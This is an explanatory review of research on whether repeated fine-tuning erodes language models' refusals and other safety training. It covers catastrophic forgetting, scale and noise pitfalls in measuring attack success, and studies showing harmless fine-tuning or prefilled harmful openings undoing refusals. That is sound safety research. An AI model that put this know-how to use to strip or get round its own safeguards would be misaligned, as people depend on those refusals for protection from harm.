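# Does each additional fine-tuning objective erode earlier aligned behaviour disproportionately?

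## How can new training undo what a model learned before?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data or rewards. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to teach behaviours such as answering in a usable format, refusing harmful requests and keeping a steady character. They often fine-tune the same models again for new skills, new customers or new safety rules, and these later rounds can weaken what the earlier ones taught. Researchers have known since 1989 that neural networks lose old learning this way. They know much less about how the loss adds up over many rounds, and whether each added objective removes more than the one before.

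### How developers build a chat model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training happens in stages, each with its own data and loss, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

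Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of web text, code and scientific writing, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but not yet useful as an assistant. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

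A further stage trains the model on preferences or rewards instead of fixed answers. Developers can collect judgments about which of two answers is better, train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a reward model (*Beyond Static Models*, 2026). For code or mathematics, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

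The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the Olmo 3 models, which were released with data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the whole process. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version was trained on 6 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 100 billion of more selective text, then on about 2.3 million demonstrations and about 200,000 preference pairs. Refusals and manners come largely from the small stages at the end.

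Other people then adapt the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 training examples and suggests starting with 50. Customers can also start from a model they have already fine-tuned, so one model may go through several rounds. OpenAI tests each result in 13 safety categories and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. OpenAI closed the service to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from active customers on January 6, 2027. Anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download, without such a test.

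### Objectives, and three ways to add them

An objective is one thing that training pushes a model towards. It can be a task, such as completing lines of Python code, or a safety goal, such as refusing to explain how to shoplift. It can also be a persona. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 for character creation because prompts did not give a consistent enough personality.

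Suppose a developer wants to combine two objectives, A and B, in one model. The simplest way is to train in sequence, first on A and then, starting from the resulting weights, on B's data alone. The developer can instead train on both jointly, mixing the examples in one run so that the loss is a weighted sum of A's and B's losses and every step reflects both. A third option is to train two copies of the same starting model, one on each objective, and combine them afterwards. Subtracting the starting weights from each trained copy's weights gives two sets of weight changes, called task vectors. Adding both task vectors to the starting weights produces a merged model, but no training step has balanced A against B.

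Real pipelines mix these methods. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi used reinforcement learning to train five experts from one checkpoint, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain. Merging the five experts' weights took a few minutes and kept most of each expert's gains. The team then tested the merged model, found remaining gaps, and targeted them with a last round of supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. For the smallest model, the mathematics recipe alone made the outputs lose their variety, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding, with two rounds of each, before training and merging further experts.

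Many of the experiments on forgetting use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) gives the formula for a single layer. The layer normally turns an input x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. With LoRA it computes (W + γBA)x + b, where γ is a scaling factor, B has d₂ rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d₁ columns. Training adjusts r(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of the d₁ × d₂ adjusted in full fine-tuning, which is a large reduction because the rank r is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, LoRA adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent as many.

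A model can forget even when its original weights, W, are frozen. Deleting the addition restores the old model exactly, but while it is in place the model runs on the sum of the two, which can behave quite differently from W alone. Kalajdzievski found that Llama 2 7B chat, an early open chat model from Meta, lost knowledge, reasoning ability and some of its safety training when fine-tuned with LoRA.

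### Catastrophic forgetting

The reason lies in the training rule itself. At each step, ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and moves a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size and L_new for the loss on the new data. The update does not include the old loss, L_old, but the old behaviour depends on the same weights, so each step also changes L_old by roughly −η(∇L_old · ∇L_new). L_old falls and the old behaviour improves if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and the reverse happens if they point in opposing ones. Ordinary fine-tuning never computes ∇L_old, so it does not detect when the old behaviour is getting worse, and with no old examples in the data, a growing error on them produces no correction.

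Suppose a customer fine-tunes a chat model on a file of Python exercises. The file contains no requests for help with shoplifting, so the training loss does not penalise an update that makes the model less likely to refuse them. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) frame the problem this way in *Unforgotten Safety*, with safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Naive fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the customer's data, so the safety loss can rise.

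A network that forgets one task while training on the next can learn both if the examples are interleaved, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. The forgetting is therefore not caused by a lack of room in the network. Weights that serve both tasks exist, but training on the new data alone does nothing to steer the network towards them.

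The early connectionists, who modelled the mind with small neural networks, expected new learning to interfere only mildly with old. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues conjectured that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 by teaching a network the 17 addition facts that involve a one, then training it on the facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100 to 20 percent within five trials of the new training, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in other networks in 1990. French attributed the forgetting to the networks' single set of shared weights, which also lets them generalise. Researchers in the 1990s tried to reduce it by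 making stored patterns overlap less or by rehearsing old examples, and in 2013 two groups showed that modern deep networks have the same problem.

The best-known answer from the deep learning era is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, put forward at DeepMind and published in a journal in 2017. It adds to the new loss a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value:

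L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ, the Fisher information, makes the pull strong for weights to which the old outputs are sensitive and weak for the rest. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Without the penalty, performance on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began, and kept falling with longer training and with each further task, though the decline did not necessarily accelerate. With the penalty, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the benefit on similar tasks, though the penalty slightly impaired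 new learning.

### Counting lost refusals

When the old behaviour came from safety training, researchers usually track two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with, such as "Explain how to shoplift without getting caught." The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones, such as a shopkeeper's question "How do shoplifters usually hide what they take?"

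Attack success rate and over-refusal should be measured together, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. For instance, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured both in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They gave their models 240 harmful prompts from HarmBench and had a second model label each reply as harmful or safe. For over-refusal, they used 750 harmless prompts, picked from two collections because they sound unsafe, and a different model to identify refusals.

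### Forgotten, or only hidden?

A model whose score falls may still hold what it learned in its weights, as early researchers suspected. French describes a "savings" test, which measures how long a network needs to relearn what it seems to have lost. Some networks that had apparently forgotten everything relearned it very fast, though later work found that this was not true of all forgetting.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that much of the forgetting in language models is shallow. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on ten examples that gave it the persona of an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score, the share of harmful prompts that it did not answer harmfully, fell from 100 percent to 0. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, and the score rose to about 99 percent.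 They argue that ten examples seem unlikely to erase safety training that typically uses over 100,000 examples.

That experiment alone is not enough to make the case, because a model that had newly learned to refuse every request would score just as well on a test made only of harmful prompts.

Zheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. To check whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost those facts would have failed.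 Copies taken after the first 150 steps scored close to 100 percent, and copies taken at the end of training still scored 96 percent. Most of the loss was therefore in what they call task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. The first 150 steps also changed the model's weights along nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid that training.

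Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that hidden knowledge can partly return without retraining on old material. They trained a model on two sets of invented facts, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly and permanently declined.

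In their explanation, the model's internal representations of different facts share a component. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts all push the same way, so each step moves every old representation in the same direction, at a speed proportional to the size of the shared component. This shift tilts all answers towards the new ones but leaves the old facts arranged much as they were relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift begins to obscure them too, because normalization rescales each representation to a fixed length, so the individual part shrinks as the shared part grows. Training then reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Small changes specific to each fact accumulate throughout, and nothing reverses them.

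Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the model trained on invented facts. When the new answers resembled those of both old sets, the pushes largely cancelled out, and there was a slow, steady decline rather than a collapse even without the subtraction.

It is uncertain how far this applies to refusals, because Palit and colleagues studied facts, and a refusal is more a habit of what to do with a fact than a stored fact. Old refusals that remain somewhere in a model's weights also do little to protect the public if the model now explains how to make a weapon. But the distinction between lost access and erosion matters for repair, which may take ten examples or a great many. It also matters for measurement, because a sudden loss of access can come early and partly reverse, while erosion builds up slowly. Researchers who test a model only at the end of each round of training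 can mistake one for the other.

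## What would it mean for the damage to grow faster than linearly?

Disproportionate erosion can mean that each new objective removes more aligned behaviour than the one before, that several objectives together remove more than the sum of what each removes alone, or that aligned behaviour declines more than the model's other abilities. An experiment can support one of these claims and contradict another. The answer also depends on what the researcher measures and on which scale, and some scales make a constant effect appear to accelerate.

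### Acceleration, superadditivity and selective loss

Let S_k be a model's safety score after training on k objectives in sequence. It could be the percentage of harmful prompts that the model does not comply with, which is 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR). The loss at step k is

d_k = S_(k−1) − S_k

The damage grows faster than linearly if each new objective lowers the score by more than the previous one did, so that d_(k+1) > d_k at each step. For example, a score that falls from 95 to 90, 80 and then 65 has losses of 5, 10 and 15 points. If the damage is linear, every d_k is the same and the score follows the straight line S_0 − k·d_1.

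Superadditivity concerns combinations. Write D(A) for the loss when a developer trains the original model on objective A alone, and D(A, B) for the loss after training on both. The damage is superadditive if

D(A, B) > D(A) + D(B)

Testing whether the damage grows faster than linearly requires a separate run for each objective. In a sequence, the losses of aligned behaviour at each step always add up to the total loss, so a sequence alone cannot show whether the objectives together do more damage than the sum of what each does on its own.

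Damage can easily show either acceleration or superadditivity without the other. Suppose objective A removes 2 points when trained alone and objective B removes 10. If a model loses 2 points to A and then 10 to B, its losses accelerate only because B is more harmful, and the damage is exactly additive. Now suppose three objectives that would each remove 5 points alone remove 5, 12 and 8 in sequence. The total of 25 points exceeds the 15 they would remove separately, so the damage is superadditive even though the third objective removed less than the second.

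Selective loss compares safety with some other ability, whose score is C:

(S_0 − S_k)/S_0 > (C_0 − C_k)/C_0

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that after Llama 2 7B chat was fine-tuned on medicine, law and programming, its combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, or by 52 percent. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.1 to 44.8, or by 3 percent. Guessing among MMLU's four options earns about 25, and the loss measured from that baseline is 6 percent, which is still far smaller. But a model can lose much more aligned behaviour than general knowledge after a single objective, so this comparison doesn't show whether later objectives do more damage than earlier ones.

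### Linear in what?

A researcher can plot damage against the number of objectives, the number of training steps, the amount of data, or the distance the model has moved in its weights or outputs. The usual measure of distance in outputs is the KL divergence, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another. A relationship that holds on one of these axes need not hold on the others.

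Suppose every training step removes exactly 0.01 points of safety, and three objectives take 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The losses are 5, 10 and 20 points, so the damage is linear in steps but accelerates with each objective. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that a larger dataset also brings more steps if the model makes the same number of passes through each dataset. Matching the number of examples does not fully solve the problem. Fraser and colleagues cut the Alpaca dataset to 14,624 examples to match Dolly, but the Dolly examples were longer, and fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on them cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for Alpaca.

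Damage can grow faster than linearly with the distance the weights have moved, yet only linearly with the number of objectives. Suppose damage equals cD², where D is that distance and c is a constant, and each of k objectives moves the weights by a length a. If all the moves point in the same direction, D = ka and the damage is ca²k², which grows faster than linearly in k. If the moves are at right angles to one another, D = a√k by Pythagoras' theorem and the damage is ca²k, which is linear in k.

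Longer training on one objective may not steadily reduce safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as they had at the start. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, however, harmfulness kept rising or stayed at its raised level. An experiment with one pass per objective could therefore show quite different damage from one with five.

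### A constant effect that looks like acceleration

The choice of vertical scale alone can make the damage appear to accelerate. An ASR must lie between 0 and 100 percent, but its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a rate p, have no limits. Suppose the ASR starts at 5 percent and each objective adds 1 to its log-odds, which multiplies the odds of compliance by about 2.72.

| Objectives trained | Log-odds | ASR | Rise in points |
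|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5.0% | |
| 1 | −1.94 | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 2 | −0.94 | 28.0% | 15.5 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 74.2% | 22.8 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 88.7% | 14.5 |

A researcher who stops after three objectives will see the damage per objective triple. A researcher whose model starts at an ASR of 50 percent will see rises of 23.1, 15.0 and 7.2 percentage points and conclude that the damage is slowing. The effects in the example also look superadditive in percentage points, since two objectives together raise the ASR by 23.0 points, while each alone would raise it by only 7.5.

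Theory gives some reason to expect log-odds to change in constant steps. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) analyse a simplified model with only two possible replies to a prompt, one good and one bad. Each step of reward training multiplies a reply's probability by e^(ηs), where s is the reward and η the step size, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The log-odds of the bad reply therefore rise by η(s_bad − s_good) at every step. The bad reply's probability p rises by roughly that amount times p(1−p). Since p(1−p) is 0.0475 when p is 5 percent and 0.25 when p is 50 percent, the same rise in log-odds increases p about five times as much at 50 percent as at 5 percent.

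Safety-trained models usually start near the bottom of the scale, where a floor effect makes early damage much less visible than later damage of the same strength. Near 100 percent, a ceiling effect hides damage again. Psychologists met the same difficulty in studies of human forgetting, where recall rates also have a floor and a ceiling. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) treats these effects as one case of a wider problem, which arises whenever the measured quantity does not change in proportion to the underlying one. Its example is a drive of 100 kilometres, where speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

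All-or-nothing scoring is the extreme version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly while a test records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1. A chat model that always gives its most probable reply behaves similarly. Fine-tuning can steadily raise the probability of complying with a prompt, but the model keeps refusing until compliance becomes more probable than refusal. If many prompts are about equally close to that point, the model starts complying with them at about the same time.

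In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument against reports that larger models gain abilities suddenly. More than 92 percent of the sudden gains reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two exam-style tests began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. A bend in a safety curve may therefore be real, but a pass-or-fail score alone cannot show that it is.

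Converting an overall ASR to log-odds does not always help either, because the ASR is an average over prompts. Suppose a model always answers 5 of 100 prompts and has log-odds of −6 of answering each of the other 95. If four objectives each add 1 to the log-odds of those 95, the overall ASR goes from 5.2 percent to 5.6, 6.7, 9.5 and 16.3. The log-odds of the average then rise by 0.08, 0.19, 0.38 and 0.62, which looks like acceleration even though each objective had the same effect on the log-odds of those 95 prompts. Real prompts differ a great deal. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a compliance rate of 46 percent on requests related to copyright, while verdicts on requests about self-harm hardly varied. It is safer to estimate the log-odds for each prompt separately, from many sampled replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to them.

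### Choosing between points and log-odds

The right scale depends on the purpose. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, describes a simulated company that tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff. The reduction is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 versus 3.4), but larger among remote staff in log-odds (1.46 versus 0.59). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should use percentage points, while one that wants to know where mentoring most reduces the underlying wish to leave should use log-odds.

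Percentage points are the right scale for measuring a chat model's expected harm per request. If users send the model in the table 1,000 harmful requests a day, the first objective adds 75 harmful answers a day and the third adds 234. A developer deciding whether to add the third objective should count those 234 answers, whatever the mechanism. Log-odds are better for comparing the strength of effects, such as those of the first and third objectives, or the fragility of models that started from different ASRs.

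The ASR of a single attempt also understates the risk from people who keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^K. If we assume ten independent attempts per prompt and the same p for every prompt, the ASR in the table becomes 40.1 percent before any fine-tuning and 73.7, 96.3 and 99.9 percent after one, two and three objectives. On this measure, the first objective does the most damage and each later one does less.

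The choice of test prompts matters for a similar reason. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included questions such as how adult websites charge their subscribers. Llama 2 7B chat had complied with 31 percent of the set without any attack. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 31 percent ASR by 24 percentage points, about three times as much as it raises a 5 percent ASR, so the same fine-tuning can look much more destructive when the test prompts are loosely chosen.

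Any series of scores that keeps falling can be turned into a straight line by stretching the scale in the right places, so a single series cannot prove that the underlying effect accelerates. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) argue that in memory experiments, a claim that recall rates fell faster in one group can be sound, while the same claim about memory strength depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

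Geoffrey Loftus showed in 1978 that the patterns that remain under every rescaling that keeps the scores in order are the ones in which an effect changes direction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. The equivalent here would be an objective that makes a fresh model safer but an already fine-tuned one less safe.

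Another test would take two copies of a model with the same ASR, one fine-tuned on a single objective and the other on four, and train both on the same new objective. If every objective moved the model by the same amount on some hidden scale, both copies would end with the same ASR. If the copy first trained on four objectives ended with a higher ASR, no choice of scale could explain the difference.

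### How noisy the measurements are

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless general-purpose datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed changed the share of requests the model complied with from 73 to 82 percent. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model, and generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

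Acceleration is especially hard to detect through such noise, because it is a difference between differences:

d_2 − d_1 = 2S_1 − S_0 − S_2

If the three scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two losses has an error of √6·σ, or about 2.4σ. A σ of 3 points would be plausible given the nine-point spread between seeds. With one run per condition, the second loss would then have to exceed the first by about 15 points to be distinguishable from noise.

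Models can be inconsistent even without further fine-tuning. Larsen tested four such models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of seed and temperature (which controls how random the replies are). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 92.5 percent of the time. Errors from relying on a single reply partly cancel out in an overall ASR, but they are a serious problem when estimating log-odds for each prompt.

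Most studies use another model to judge the replies, and the judge makes errors too. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured ASR = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

where a is the true ASR, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured ASR can therefore never fall below the FPR or rise above the TPR, on average. If those two error rates stayed constant, they would only compress the damage curve, without bending it.

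But fine-tuning changes the model's replies, which can change how often the judge mislabels them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began answering harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used judge model, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so models that had lost the ability to answer were scored as less safe. Suppose the true ASR stays at 10 percent while the share of safe replies that the judge wrongly flags rises from 2 to 10 to 25 percent over a sequence of fine-tuning stages. The measured ASR then rises from 11.8 to 19.0 to 32.5 percent, so the damage appears to accelerate even though the model's safety has not changed.

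### A fair test

A fair test of acceleration needs at least five or so objectives, because the first three steps of an S-shaped curve look like the start of a curve that keeps accelerating. It also needs varied orders, since a harmful objective that always comes last will look like acceleration. With five objectives, five well-chosen orders out of the 120 possible put every objective in every position once. Averaging d_k over those orders removes most of the effect of differences between individual objectives. Guo and colleagues tried two of the six possible orders of their three domains.

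Researchers should give each objective the same number of steps and tokens, and run every sequence of objectives with several seeds. The safety measure should start well away from its floor, which may mean using harder prompts or recording the probability of refusal instead of just whether the model refused. Researchers should also check that the replies still make sense.

The test also needs a control that gives the model the same total amount of training on a single objective. The researcher splits that objective's data into five fresh portions and restarts the learning-rate schedule at each one, as in the mixed sequence. If the losses in aligned behaviour accelerate just as much in the control, the acceleration is due to the amount of training rather than the number of objectives.

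Testing for superadditivity requires a factorial design, which compares training on neither objective, on each alone and on both. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* used this design to separate the effects of two protective methods, and the same design would work equally well for two objectives. The five orders already provide part of the data, because each objective comes first in one of them, where its effect on the original model can be measured alone.

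With five seeds, the five orders take 125 rounds of fine-tuning, and controls for all five objectives take another 125. Guo and colleagues needed about 7 hours and 47 minutes to run three rounds with their protective method on two A100 graphics processors. At that speed, the full test of one small model would take about 27 days.

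## How much aligned behaviour does one harmless fine-tuning run remove?

After one round of fine-tuning on harmless data, some models refuse harmful requests as reliably as before, while others comply with most of them. The outcome depends on the starting model and the data, and perhaps most of all on whether the training adjusts all the weights or only a small set added to the model. The amount of aligned behaviour lost in one run is the baseline for judging whether a second or third objective removes more.

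### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that well-meaning customers could accidentally weaken the safeguards of two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B chat. They had set out to test how easily an attacker could remove those safeguards.

They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama 2 runs updated all the weights using the officially recommended settings. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that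 scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. For comparison, training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0 percent in Llama 2.

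After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more aligned behaviour than Llama 2 when measured in percentage points, but less when measured in log-odds. The rate of harmful replies rose by 26.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15.8 in Llama 2, while the log-odds rose by about 2.1 and 4.2, respectively. The log-odds figure for Llama 2 is uncertain because its starting rate of 0.3 percent represents a single reply out of 330.

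In both models, safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safeguards further, while extra passes through Alpaca did not always do so. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might make them less likely to refuse, but they did not test which was right.

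### Newer models

Most later studies have found the same effect. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, fine-tuning made the open models substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset. Alssum and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B rose after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Larger models are affected too. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass through Dolly substantially raised harmfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1. They reached 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.204 and 0.224 for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba.

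There are several exceptions, in which harmless fine-tuning removed little aligned behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained two models on three narrow tasks. The attack success rate of Llama 2 7B chat rose from 1.5 percent to 23.4 after training on summaries of chat conversations and to 15.4 after database queries, but only to 3.3 after GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma 1.1 7B's rate rose from 1.8 percent to between 2.0 and 2.9 on all three tasks. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on GSM8K.

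A few models became safer after fine-tuning. Of the four small models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained, only Llama 3.2 1B became more harmful on average, and Qwen3 4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, improved. GPT-4o-mini also gave fewer harmful answers after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it, and they attribute this to safeguards in OpenAI's service. Among medical models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

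Low initial safety does not reliably predict a large loss of safety. *DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral, the least safe of its models before fine-tuning, lost a lot of safety even at a low learning rate, the opposite of what happened to Qwen3 4B. Some harmless examples also reduce safety far more than others.

The sharpest apparent contradiction is between two results from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used a cleaned version of the dataset, the model's average harm score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent.

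The most likely explanation is the training method. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo, Chen and colleagues adjusted all the weights and made five passes through the examples. When the second group used LoRA, the ASR was only 2.4 percent after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8 percent after 5,000. The two groups also used different test prompts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

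Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 10,000 more refusals, which brought its attack success rate (ASR) to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the ASR to 59.6 percent. A copy trained on only 256 more refusals also began at zero, but the same fine-tuning raised its ASR to 85.7 percent, higher than that of the model with no extra safety training.

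### Refusals that rest on a few opening words

Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama 3.2 1B had generated itself, then fine-tuned the model on them. The model lost far less safety than it did with the original answers. Most of the original loss must therefore come from something new in the content or format of those answers, rather than from fine-tuning alone.

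Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusals are fragile because safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2 7B chat opened 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1 percent. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin a sentence that way rarely go on to help.

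Safety training can succeed by making the model likely to open its answer with a refusal, while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chat model and the base model gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B chat continued it harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases.

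The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations do not start explaining how to make a bomb and then refuse halfway through. During reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so the training rarely penalises one.

Harmless fine-tuning data raises the probability of openings other than refusals, because its answers go straight to the task. If this change spreads to harmful prompts, the model may not begin its response with a refusal, and it is unlikely to refuse later in the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by penalising changes to the first five tokens heavily and later changes lightly. After fine-tuning on chat summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2 percent with this penalty and 23.4 percent without it, while the summaries' quality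 score was almost as high (50.1 compared with 51.7).

That is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, since changing the suspected cause largely removed the damage. It doesn't explain why models differ so much. Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7 percent of its replies to harmful instructions with "I am unable", so its refusals looked just as formulaic, yet it lost almost nothing on the same three tasks.

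### Training against the refusal

Wang and colleagues look for the cause in the behaviour that the training data changes. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the data pairs such a request with a helpful answer, training has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse it, which may also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Training on harmful answers reverses refusals in the same way, but with different prompts.

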